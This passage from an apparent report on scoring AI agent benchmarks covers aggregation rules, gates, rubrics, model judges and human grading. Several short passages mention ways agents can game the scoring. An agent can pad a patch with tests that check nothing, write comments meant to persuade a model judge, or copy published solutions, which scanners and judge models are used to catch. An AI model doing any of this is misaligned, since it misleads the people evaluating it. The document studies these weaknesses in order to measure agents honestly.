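They also point out that the order of events doesn't show whether an agent understood a reply. In the office example, the log shows that the agent in run B made the folder public, but not whether it misread the setting, forgot the rule or knowingly ignored it. The verdict is the same in each case, but a developer needs to know which it was to prevent it from happening again.

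Rules about order can also reject good work. In SWE-Shift, an agent fails if it makes a correct edit, then notices that its workspace has changed and verifies that the edit still works. It fails because it should have checked for changes before editing. That is reasonable if acting on old information could do lasting damage, but harsh for an edit that takes a second to reverse. *AgentLens* found that some coding agents pass using unconventional but valid methods. Forbidding specific actions is safer than prescribing a sequence, because it allows approaches the task's author didn't think of.

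False alarms also add up over a long run. If a checker wrongly flags each innocent call with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that it flags a run of n innocent calls at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses a model to check agents' calls against written policies, and calculates how false alarms add up over runs that average about 15 calls. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per call, the checker would flag 14% of runs in which the agent did nothing wrong, and with a rate of 5% it would flag 54%. If runs had 100 calls, it would flag 63% of them even at the 1% rate. *AgentPolicyForge* therefore has the model review each suspected violation a second time before counting it.

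## Partial progress and how checks are combined

An agent's own mistakes add up over a long task in the same way as a checker's false alarms. Suppose a task has 20 requirements with one check each, and an agent meets each requirement with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average it passes 95% of the checks, but the chance that it passes all 20 is only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a run succeeds only when every check passes, this agent fails almost two-thirds of the time. A run that meets 19 of the 20 requirements scores zero, the same as a run that meets none.

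The success rate also depends on whether failures tend to occur together. If all of this agent's failures fall in the same runs, it passes every check in 95% of runs and none in the other 5%. If the failures are spread evenly, every run fails exactly one check, so the success rate is 0%. An agent that passes 95% of checks on average can therefore have a success rate anywhere between 0% and 95%.

### The main rules

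Let cᵢ be 1 if check i passes and 0 if it fails, and let wᵢ be the weight of that check. The weighted share of checks passed is

S = Σwᵢcᵢ / Σwᵢ.

All-or-nothing success is the product of the results,

A = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ,

which is 1 only if every check passes. τ-bench and SWE-bench both work this way, and SlopCodeBench's strict score extends the rule to the tests from earlier checkpoints.

A threshold turns the share of marks an agent earns into a pass or fail. In *AgencyBench* (2026), for example, an agent passes a task if it gets at least 60% of the marks.

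A gate makes certain checks mandatory. If G is the product of the mandatory checks and S is the weighted share of checks passed, the score is G × S, so failing any mandatory check sets the score to zero. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) uses gates for banking tasks in which agents must, for instance, get a payment approved before making it. FrontierCode's blockers have a similar effect. A gated score is the same as the weighted share when no checks are mandatory, and the same as all-or-nothing success when every check is.

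Benchmark developers can also award points at checkpoints along the way. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, did this early on, for 175 tasks in a simulated software company. One task has checkpoints for downloading a program's source code, building the program and starting its server. The score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × A.

An agent that earns three-quarters of a task's points without completing it scores 0.375, while one that completes the task scores 1. The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and averaged 39.3% with partial credit. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of the points overall and about 26% of the points on the tasks it did not complete.

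### How two agents can change places

In an invented example, two agents attempt ten tasks, each with 20 equally weighted checks. Agent C passes 19 checks on every task. Agent D passes all 20 on six tasks and ten on each of the other four.

| Rule | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted share | 95% | 80% |
| Threshold at 90% | 100% | 60% |
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 60% |
| TheAgentCompany's formula | 47.5% | 70% |

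C does better under the first two rules and D under the other two. The reason is that an agent's average share depends on two things, how often it succeeds and how far it gets when it fails. If p is its success rate and q is its average share on failed tasks, then

average share = p + (1 − p)q.

C has p = 0 and q = 0.95, while D has p = 0.6 and q = 0.5. All-or-nothing scoring reports only p.

This happens with real agents too. *ClawMark* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 office tasks, each lasting two to six simulated working days. The agents used files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and a spreadsheet, some of which changed overnight without notice. Fixed programs scored everything, using 1,537 checks in total and 6 to 29 per task. The table shows the weighted score and the share of tasks on which every check passed. It also shows the average score on the remaining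 tasks, calculated from the formula above, and failures of the 55 "red-line" checks, which cover things a colleague must never do, such as leaking data.

| Model | Weighted score | Full success | Average score on failed tasks | Red-line failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8 | 14% | 72 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 20% | 68 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 9% | 69 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.4 | 7% | 66 | 4 |
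| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 8% | 65 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 57.2 | 5% | 55 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.0 | 0% | 56 | 5 |

Sonnet has the highest weighted score, but Opus completed six more tasks. Sonnet's failed runs got a little further on average. Both differences could be noise, since the main results come from one run per task. Meng and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times with two of the models, and the weighted scores varied by 1.0 and 2.8 points. Sonnet's lead is only 1.2 points.

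The gap between the two kinds of score is much larger than the noise, and it would be larger still if failures were independent. The models failed 31.6% of all checks. With independent failures at that rate, they would complete only 0.3% of tasks with 15 checks and 10% of tasks with six, the fewest in the benchmark. They actually completed 9% of tasks on average, so their failures must cluster. Some tasks are harder (the models averaged about 35 points on project management), and some models are weaker. A single mistake can also fail several checks. For example, an agent that misses a changed price may get the budget, the spreadsheet and the email to the client wrong.

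In *ClawMark*, the two scores put the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship). Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement in *ClawForge*, which tested seven models on 362 command-line tasks that start from half-finished or outdated work, such as a release plan with some steps already in place. Their partial-credit score is a weighted average like S, except that a single check can award a fraction of a mark.

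Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict accuracy, 45.3%, but ranked fifth on partial credit with 0.79. GPT-5.3-Codex ranked first on partial credit with 0.82 and fourth on strict accuracy with 40.6%. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.11. The models' strict scores were all within ten points of each other, so some of this disagreement is probably noise. The contrast was sharper on tasks that require repairing an existing record, where Codex scored 0.68 on partial credit and Opus scored 0.50, but Codex completed only 13% of the tasks and Opus completed 29%.

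### How much the rule matters

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 30 agent benchmarks. Three of these had separate results for several checks per task, so the same runs could be scored in different ways.

| Benchmark | All checks passed | Average share of checks | At least half passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
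| τ²-bench | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The legal tasks have about 60 checks each, and the rule for combining them determines whether agents appear to fail almost completely or to do nearly a third of the work. All-or-nothing scoring is a real problem when a run meets 19 of 20 requirements, but few failures on these benchmarks were near misses. Only 8.2% of the legal runs failed after passing at least 80% of their checks, and the figures for the other two benchmarks were 1.1% and zero.

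The order of the agents hardly changed. The rank correlations between all-or-nothing and average-share scores were 0.975, 0.986 and 1.000. Krsteski and colleagues warn that the sample is small, with only five agents on the legal tasks. The choice of rule probably matters most when agents are close in ability, as in *ClawForge*, because an agent that is much better than another will usually win under any sensible rule.

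What earns partial credit can also affect how models rank. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) gives partial credit for decisions that are acceptable but not the best, such as flagging a bad Wikipedia edit instead of reverting it. Counting only the best decision ranked models almost the same way on Reddit tasks (correlation 0.94), but quite differently on shopping (0.58) and Wikipedia tasks (0.33).

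### When partial credit misleads

Some checks are easy to pass, and an agent can pass a few by doing nothing. In one *ClawForge* task, part of the preparation for a product release in Berlin is already in place, and the agent has to write a handover file and add a missing meeting to the calendar without disturbing the rest. Four of the checks test whether the existing task is present, whether it has no duplicate, whether the new file exists and whether the new meeting exists. An idle agent passes the first two, so it would get half the credit for these four if they were weighted equally.

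These checks are still useful, because they catch agents that delete or duplicate existing work. The simplest correction is to run an idle agent and measure progress from its score. If the idle agent scores S₀, the corrected score is

(S − S₀) / (1 − S₀).

With S₀ = 0.5, an agent that scores 0.75 has made half of the possible progress. Adjusting for S₀ doesn't help with checks that an agent can pass by taking a trivial action, such as opening the right file.

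Unfinished work can also be worse than none. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer, and four equally weighted checks cover whether a refund was issued, whether the amount was right, whether it went to the right card, and whether it was entered in the order's record. An agent that refunds the right amount to the right card but doesn't record it scores 75%, while an agent that does nothing scores zero. The shop may well prefer the agent that does nothing, because the next employee to open the order won't see the unrecorded refund and may issue a second one.

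Lai and colleagues saw agents leave work in this kind of state. One task was to replace an outdated step in a release plan for Seattle. Agents often removed the old step without adding the new one, leaving the plan with no next step, or added the new step but kept the old one, leaving two that contradicted each other. No model completed more than about 17% of such replacement tasks, although many earned substantial partial credit.

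Checking each action separately can miss faults in their combined effect. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, an agent has to credit a customer for two returned payments and charge the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agents deducted the fees from the credits and then charged the fees again. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but in 23 of these attempts the customer ended up $344.20 short. A check on the final balance catches this, but the agents would get full marks if the scorer only checked that a credit and a fee charge exist.

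Penalties can make harmful work score less than no work. *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, subtracts marks for listed mistakes and lets the score fall below zero, because a floor at zero would hide the harm. In the refund example, a penalty of four points for an unrecorded refund would turn three points into minus one, and the idle agent would score higher. But a penalty covers only the mistakes the task's author thought of.

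### Whether to score the steps in between

Checkpoints can force agents to follow one route, just as rules about the order of tool calls can. An agent that finds a shortcut past a checkpoint loses that checkpoint's points even if the final work is perfect.

Diks and colleagues decided against scoring intermediate steps in their spatial biology benchmark because they found that specifying the steps could reveal the intended solution or bias the agent's analysis. A program can usually check an intermediate result only if the task tells the agent to save that result in a set format. In the lung tumour task, a common mistake is to match tumour regions to metastases by their gene activity instead of by the inherited edits that record their ancestry. Asking the agent for a table of regions matched by those edits would reveal the most important decision.

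The official score was still an exact check on the final answer. Language models also judged how far each run had got through the main decisions, but only for diagnosis. These progress scores contain information that the official score lacks. Of the judged runs, 5.9% passed, while 94.2% got some credit for progress. Passing runs averaged 72% on progress and failing runs averaged 46%.

Progress still correlated only weakly with success (0.24). GPT-5.4 averaged about 63% on progress and passed four of its 72 attempts when run in the same program as the other judged models. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged only 46.5% on progress but passed eight, which tied for the best result in the benchmark. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may have reached correct answers by routes that the progress criteria undervalued, or that some of the official answers may be wrong.

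Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) make the opposite case in *StagedWorkspace*. They study agents that work with documents and spreadsheets, often using both the original file and a searchable text copy. If an agent edits the file and the copy isn't updated, the agent may rely on outdated information. Their system labels each copy with the file version it came from and records every change.

When an agent fails a task with several steps, its final document doesn't show whether it searched badly, misread a table or made a faulty edit. In one task, agents had to find instructions in a guide and use them to filter a workbook of 3,000 rows. An agent with the original files but no searchable copies could open the workbook but got the filter wrong. An agent with searchable copies but no original files could find the instructions but couldn't apply them. Both failures get the same score if only the final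 answer is checked. On 188 of 452 professional tasks, at least one model scored zero under every version of the setup, so its scores didn't show whether the setup had helped with part of the work.

Hua and colleagues therefore want future benchmarks to score the evidence an agent found and the edits it made, as well as the finished work. They read and labelled runs by hand to recover some of this information, but did not build such a benchmark.

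The two positions conflict less than they seem to. *StagedWorkspace* records searches and edits automatically, so a scorer could inspect them afterwards without asking the agent for intermediate results, a request that would reveal the solution. Checking whether an edit damaged a file is also fair whichever route the agent takes. Requiring a particular source is more doubtful because the same figure may appear in several documents. In open-ended research, it may also be impossible to list every good intermediate step.

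### Weights and gates

The weights in a score reflect someone's judgement about what matters. In *ClawMark*, red-line checks have high weights but do not act as gates. In an insurance task, Kimi K2.5 approved a claim a day before receiving the technical report needed for the decision. This lowered its weighted score from 58.1% to 48.8%. The failed check had a weight of 2, so passing two more checks of weight 1 would have made up the loss, though an insurer might not agree that those passes make up for approving a claim too early.

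*VibeLifeBench* (2026) has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In its 200 tasks, agents manage everyday matters, such as a family trip or a rental dispute, over several simulated weeks. The tasks have 12,261 weighted checks in total, and safety checks are among the most heavily weighted. Checks on the final result and on rules that apply throughout the task make up 19.1% of the checks but 26.8% of the weight.

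Without a gate, these weights only make it harder for an agent to hide an unsafe action behind many routine successes, though the paper says they prevent it. In a typical task with 58 checks, a final or task-wide check is worth about 2.4 points out of 100 on average, and a routine check about 1.6. The heaviest safety checks are worth more than this average, but an agent can still make up for failing one by passing enough routine checks.

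The weights affect the scores. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models, averaged 32.5 out of 100, although its published pass rates imply that it passed about 42% of all checks. It probably did worse on the heavily weighted checks.

Rankings may be less sensitive to the weights. *BankerToolBench* (2026) had at least four experienced bankers agree on the weights for each investment banking task, then tested other weights. No model moved by more than one place. This is reassuring for a leaderboard, but it doesn't settle whether a particular violation should lose an agent 2% of the marks or all of them.

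A gate avoids the need to decide how many points a violation should lose, but it sets the score to zero however serious the violation is. Rupawalla gives zero to payments made without approval and to five payments that were $20.47 below the approved amount. Both break the rule, but most banks would worry more about the unapproved payments. Gates also make scorer errors more damaging, because a single false alarm sets the score to zero. With 20 mandatory checks and an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, about 18% of perfect runs would score zero, whereas the weighted share would fall by only one percentage point on average.

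### Choosing a rule

The weighted share is usually the most informative score for comparing weak agents. Kimi K2.5 completed none of *ClawMark*'s tasks, so all-or-nothing scoring can't distinguish it from an idle agent or show whether the next version is slightly better. The share can do both if the developers subtract what an idle agent would get and repeat the runs often enough to measure the noise. It measures progress on the checks, though, so an agent with a share of 60% has not necessarily done 60% of the useful work.

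To learn why an agent fails, a developer needs the individual check results more than any combined score. In *ClawMark*, agents failed 56.5% of the checks on noticing unannounced changes and 53.6% of those on saving their work to the right service, compared with 31.6% of checks overall. In *Bank-World*'s single-turn tasks, agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 of 800 attempts but left the required actions incomplete in 173 of those 574. Those 173 attempts need a different fix from the attempts with bad decisions.

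The most relevant figure for deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised is how often it meets every essential requirement. A run should fail if it misses any essential check, but not if it misses only cosmetic ones. Serious violations need a separate count, because a failed run that changed nothing is much less worrying than one that approved a claim too early. If a person will finish the agent's work, partial progress is valuable, but the useful measure is how much work remains. METR's maintainers estimated this directly by rating how close each patch was to being mergeable.

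Consistency matters for this decision too. In *Bank-World*, each model attempted 25 single-turn tasks eight times each. Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.51 against 0.44), while Opus had slightly more full successes (84 of 200 attempts against 77). Both differences are within the margin of error. But Opus succeeded on all eight attempts for six tasks, while Gemini did so for none. A bank looking for tasks to automate would have six candidates with Opus, but it would need to test them further, because eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 63%.

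## Grading with rubrics, model judges and human reviewers

A score can't include credit for something that nobody checked, however the checks are combined. Some important qualities of a piece of work take judgement to assess, such as whether code is readable or a report answers the client's question. Benchmark developers add this judgement through rubrics. Experts write the criteria, and a test program, a model judge or a person decides whether a submission meets each one.

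### How FrontierCode grades a patch

The coding benchmark FrontierCode, which Cognition launched in June 2026, uses both programs and models to apply its criteria. It is meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's patch. At launch it had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, whose maintainers built the tasks and wrote the criteria. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. Agents also get the project's guidelines on testing and style, and have to infer the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

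The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, which are faults that would stop a merge. Wrong behaviour is one, but so are code that runs too slowly and changes that go beyond the task. The other criteria, such as readability, carry weights. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a solution to a task in the current version scores zero if it fails any blocker and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all. If the score rises in proportion to the remaining weights, it is

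score = B × (0.7 + 0.3q),

where B is 1 if the solution passes every blocker and 0 otherwise, and q is the weighted share of the other criteria that it meets. A solution that passes all the blockers and ignores every other preference gets 70%.

Cognition lists six methods for checking a criterion:

| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The scorer runs tests that the agent has not seen |
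| Commands | The scorer runs the project's own build and style checks |
| Reversed tests | The scorer runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| Adapted tests | A model edits the tests or the program so that they fit together, and the scorer then runs the tests |
| Scope limits | The scorer checks which files changed and by how many lines, and a model may check where in a file the changes are |
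| Model judge | A model compares the patch with a written criterion and gives a score, which must reach a threshold |

METR's staff found too few tests in 14 of the 15 submissions they reviewed, and an agent could hide this problem by adding tests that check nothing. Reversed tests can expose such additions, because a test written for a bug fix should fail on code that still has the bug. The method is weaker for new features. In the archive case, any test that runs `import archive` fails on the old code because the command doesn't exist there, even if the test never checks what arrived in the library.

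Adapted tests are meant to prevent false failures like the one in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the instruction never mentioned. A model can change the name in the test to the one the agent chose. The result still comes from running an ordinary test, but it now depends on the model's judgment of which differences are superficial, and that judgment could be wrong. If the archive instruction had required the error message on the normal output channel, adapting test 5 to read the error channel would create a false pass.

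Each task's author also tests the rubric, first by trying to get a good score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and then by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for other ways to cheat. These controls are much the same as the near-misses and valid alternatives in *Veritas*. Rubrics need one more control because two working solutions can deserve different scores, so the author writes four solutions of different quality, aimed at scores from 0 to 100%, to confirm that the rubric gives them different scores.

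### Identical output, different code

One FrontierCode task, from a C++ project, shows what a maintainer's criterion can add to tests. The agent has to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it wherever the program prints a warning. The helper adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error.

Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the helper:

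`LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n" << "Second line\n";`

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line only and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

`LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"; std::cerr << "Second line\n";`

Users see the same text either way. But if someone later changes the helper to write warnings to a file, the second version will put the first line in the file and leave the rest on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scored zero.

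A score of zero is harsh for a fault that a reviewer could explain in a sentence and an agent could fix in a minute. As in METR's study, the agent gets no chance to respond to comments. But the objection is more than a matter of taste, because it predicts a specific bug. A program could test for that bug by redirecting the helper to a file and checking that no part of the warning still appears on the screen. Writing the criterion took judgement, because somebody had to notice that mixing the two styles would cause trouble, but applying it could be mechanical.

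### FrontierCode's scores

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks with 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Opus scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Each set includes the smaller ones, so these figures imply that Opus scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. These are estimates because Cognition reports each score at the reasoning effort that gave the best result. The headline score of 13.4% is therefore low largely because it covers only the hardest tasks.

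In October 2026 Cognition replaced these tasks with a harder set. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the new version covers 55% more projects, has 43% more blockers and includes security fixes and performance work. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if the instruction describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both. Scores from the two versions can't be compared directly because both the tasks and the standards changed.

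The table shows the scores Cognition published for version 2.0. Each score could come from a range of pass rates, given in the last column, because every passing solution earns between 70% and 100%.

| Model | Score | Attempts that passed every blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 46–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 43–61% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 29–41% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 26–38% |
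| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 24–35% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 24–34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 19–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 18–25% |

The ranges for Opus 5.5 and Astra overlap almost completely, so Astra may have produced more passing solutions than Opus.

A failing score also doesn't prove that a real project would have rejected the patch. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Some of these differences come from Cognition's audits, which often found edge cases the merged code had missed. In one audit, an agent found a security flaw in the merged code. Some merged human patches would therefore probably fail FrontierCode, even though it is meant to measure whether patches are mergeable. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of merged human patches, so it would help to know how human contributors score under FrontierCode's criteria.

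Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells Devin and trains its own coding models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised its newest model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. But SWE-2 ranks only sixth in the table above, so Cognition has not built a benchmark that its own model wins. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which it led by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so its advantage over K3 didn't depend on the older tasks.

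The tasks are private, which makes it harder for models to memorise the answers but also keeps outsiders from checking the criteria. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because it could read the tasks. Artificial Analysis runs all 132 tasks of version 2.0 itself and chooses its own model judge. Its results provide a check on Cognition's runs, but they depend on the same rubrics. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition's data, so it is not a second measurement.

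Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. A company that keeps its tasks private could still publish much of this, though not the hidden requirements in full.

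An audit trail would also help settle what Cognition means by 81% fewer errors. Its launch post describes this in one place as an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-bench Pro, and in another as 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. If an older benchmark produced ten false passes and ten false failures, an 81% cut in all errors would leave about four in total. An 81% cut in false passes alone would leave about two of those, but all ten false failures could remain. There could even be more false failures, since stricter criteria tend to reject more good work.

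### How reliable model judges are

Model judges seem to do well when they have a narrow question and the evidence to answer it. Cao and colleagues checked the airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged for a violation or a false statement, and confirmed the flag in about 94% to 95% of them. In the audit of ScopeBench, the model judge missed none of the 36 violations that people identified, but it also flagged some runs that had no violation.

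Model judges do worse when evidence is missing or the categories are vague. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found far fewer wrongly rejected runs when it had no screenshots, and the two models often disagreed about what type of mistake an agent had made.

A benchmark may, by design, withhold evidence from the judge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of business projects in which agents work from thousands of source files. The model judge that applies the rubric is given the submitted work but not those files. It is instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, but not whether the sources support them. An invented citation in the right format would therefore satisfy a criterion that only requires a citation. Other criteria can still catch a wrong figure if they state the correct one.

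A judge's verdict can also depend on how someone has phrased the criterion. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of 124 questions about code repositories, with 1,306 criteria in total. It reworded 127 of them, about one in ten, to get more consistent verdicts. It also has the judge vote five times on each criterion. To see why, suppose a judge is right about any one criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that at least three votes out of five are right is

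0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991.

In this benchmark, each question has about ten criteria, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. With a single vote on each criterion, a perfect answer would pass only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), compared with about 92% with five votes. The gain depends on the errors being independent, and a judge that misinterprets a criterion is likely to make the same mistake in all five votes.

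A judge may also favour work by its own model or related ones. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase with judges from three companies. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apply the rubric, and a newer trio compares submissions. Each verdict comes from a single judge, and a given rubric criterion always goes to the same judge so that results stay comparable.

This spreads the bias out without removing it. Suppose each judge adds six points to the scores of models from its own family. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, GPT models would gain six points. With the panel, Claude, GPT and Gemini models would each gain about two. The comparison among those three families would be fair, but a Kimi model would still be at a disadvantage of about two points.

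Judges also read text that the agent wrote, so the agent can influence them. A functional test runs the code, and comments don't affect its result, but a model judge may read a comment claiming that the code is thoroughly tested. An agent trained on such a judge's scores could learn to write more persuasive comments instead of better code. Fixed checks that only match text have a similar weakness, which is why LSCBench attacks the running program instead.

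### Disagreement among people

Model judges are usually checked against human reviewers, but human reviewers also disagree. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro produced different counts of broken tasks.

One person's standard can also change over an evening. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety contest, seven of them in one sitting. He had written down some standards in advance, and a script he used to monitor the grades showed that his standard had dropped by three-quarters of a level. This is a single anecdote, but the problem is easy to reproduce wherever people grade many submissions in a row. Model judges can avoid this drift because a developer can start each verdict with no memory of the previous submission.

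Disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose two experts each give the right answer to a yes-or-no criterion 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

If two experts grade work as pass or fail, and each is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently, they will agree with each other 82% of the time. A judge that agrees with one of them 82% of the time is therefore doing as well as a second expert would, and even a perfect judge would agree with either expert only 90% of the time. An agreement rate means little unless the researchers also report how often the experts agree with each other. Even with that comparison, a judge will look more accurate than it is if it has learned a mistaken belief that the experts share.

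### Reports, legal documents and tax returns

Most office work can't be tested by running it, as code can. Two good market analyses may have different structures and emphasise different points, so a program can't grade them by comparing them with a reference solution. Developers instead use a rubric, compare submissions with each other, or do both.

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks. Judges mark the files an agent submits for each task against pass-or-fail criteria. They also compare pairs of submissions, deciding separately which has the better analysis and which looks more professional. Separating these questions makes it harder for attractive formatting to pass for good analysis, although both answers count towards the overall result. GDPval-AA, a set of 220 tasks based on OpenAI's GDPval, relies entirely on a panel of judges comparing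 submissions.

Artificial Analysis turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, a system from chess. On the usual scale, a model whose rating is d points higher than another's should win a comparison with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. AA-Briefcase also allows for unreliable judges, using a method called Crowd-BT. If a judge reports the better submission with probability η and the worse one otherwise, the observed share of wins is

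ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p).

If the stronger model's work is better in 80% of comparisons (p = 0.8) and the judge picks the better work 90% of the time (η = 0.9), the stronger model wins only 74% of its comparisons. Ratings that ignored the judge's errors would therefore make the two models look closer than they are. Correcting for these errors changed the ratings but mostly kept the models in the same order. The correction can handle random errors, but not a preference that all the judges share, such as a liking for long reports.

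Ratings based on comparisons show only which work is better, so a model could win nearly every comparison with reports that no client would accept. A rubric can set an absolute standard, and agents often look much worse when judged against one. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which agents must also spot issues that the client overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, where passing meant earning at least 95% of the marks. An agent can therefore pass despite small omissions, but it can also pass despite an error that costs the client a large penalty if that error is worth less than 5% of the marks.

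Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, has a stricter rule. Three judges read each document, and the document's score is the share of judges that find it meets every criterion. A document scores zero if it contains a material hallucination (an invented claim that matters). An average of 67% could mean that all three judges passed two-thirds of the documents and none passed the rest, or that two of the three passed each document. In the second case, the score would depend as much on the judges as on the agent.

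Some office work doesn't need a judge because it leaves records that a program can check. Fixed programs graded all of ClawMark's simulated office tasks. AutomationBench-AA also grades its 657 tasks this way, in simulated business applications such as email, spreadsheets and customer databases. It divides its checks into objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. The score is the share of objectives that the agent meets, or zero if it breaks any guardrail. An idle agent therefore earns nothing for leaving existing records alone, whereas in ClawForge it would get undeserved partial credit. Such checks can confirm that the right customer received an email, but they can't assess whether the email was tactful.

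### The case for leaving judges out

Model judges are harder to preserve than fixed checks. When Artificial Analysis changed the judge for its repository questions from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, it also introduced the five votes and the reworded criteria, so an agent's score could have changed even if its answers had not. The alternative is to keep an old judge so that scores stay comparable. Artificial Analysis still grades the medical benchmark HealthBench with GPT-4.1, which is far behind the models it now grades. Researchers may also lose track of which judge they used. Dong and colleagues recorded that one of their two judges was a Claude Sonnet model, but not which version.

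Judging every criterion takes a lot of work. For the repository questions, each agent makes three attempts, so grading one agent takes

1,306 criteria × 3 attempts × 5 votes = 19,590 verdicts.

If a person needed one minute per criterion and judged each only once, the same job would take about 65 hours. Schipper's contest had 234 entries, and the organisers allowed 20 to 30 minutes for an expert to read each report, so reading every entry once would take 78 to 117 hours.

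Writing the criteria also takes a lot of time. Cognition says its developers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 5,000 hours for the 132 tasks in version 2.0. OSWorld took roughly a third as many hours. In both cases, developers can reuse the work for every new model.

Dong and colleagues add that every judge is another measuring instrument that someone has to validate. If a pass rate depends on both a test suite and a judge, a fault in either could produce a surprising result. This is a good reason to report their results separately, so that a reader who distrusts the judge can still use the test results.

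Keeping models out of scoring altogether is becoming difficult, even on benchmarks that grade with tests. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 command-line tasks with ordinary test suites, but the tasks and reference solutions are public, and agents may find them on the web during a run. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 therefore reads the full trace of every run that passes the tests, and changes the score to zero if the agent under test copied the answer. Agents are allowed to read a library's documentation. They are also allowed to search for a published solution, as long as they don't find one and then solve the task independently. It would be hard to separate these cases with a fixed rule, because the same web search can lead to a copied answer in one run and not in another.

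Artificial Analysis uses a cheaper method for FrontierCode. A program scans each trace for signs of cheating, and some signs, such as opening the original pull request, immediately set the score to zero. Only ambiguous cases among the passing runs go to a model judge, which limits the cost and the number of scores that depend on judgement. But the judge is Claude Opus 5.5, the top model in Cognition's table, so it also decides whether its own suspicious runs count.

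### Evaluating the whole development system

Benchmarks usually report a judge's verdicts, like test results, under the name of a model. In their position paper, Gorinova and colleagues argue that the model is only one part of what a benchmark measures. A model works inside an agent program, which supplies its instructions and tools and controls what happens after an error. On one Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 58.0% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and on 79.8% in a program called ForgeCode. That gap of almost 22 points is as large as the gap between some generations of models. Some of it might not carry over to other work, because developers can tune an agent program to a public set of tasks.

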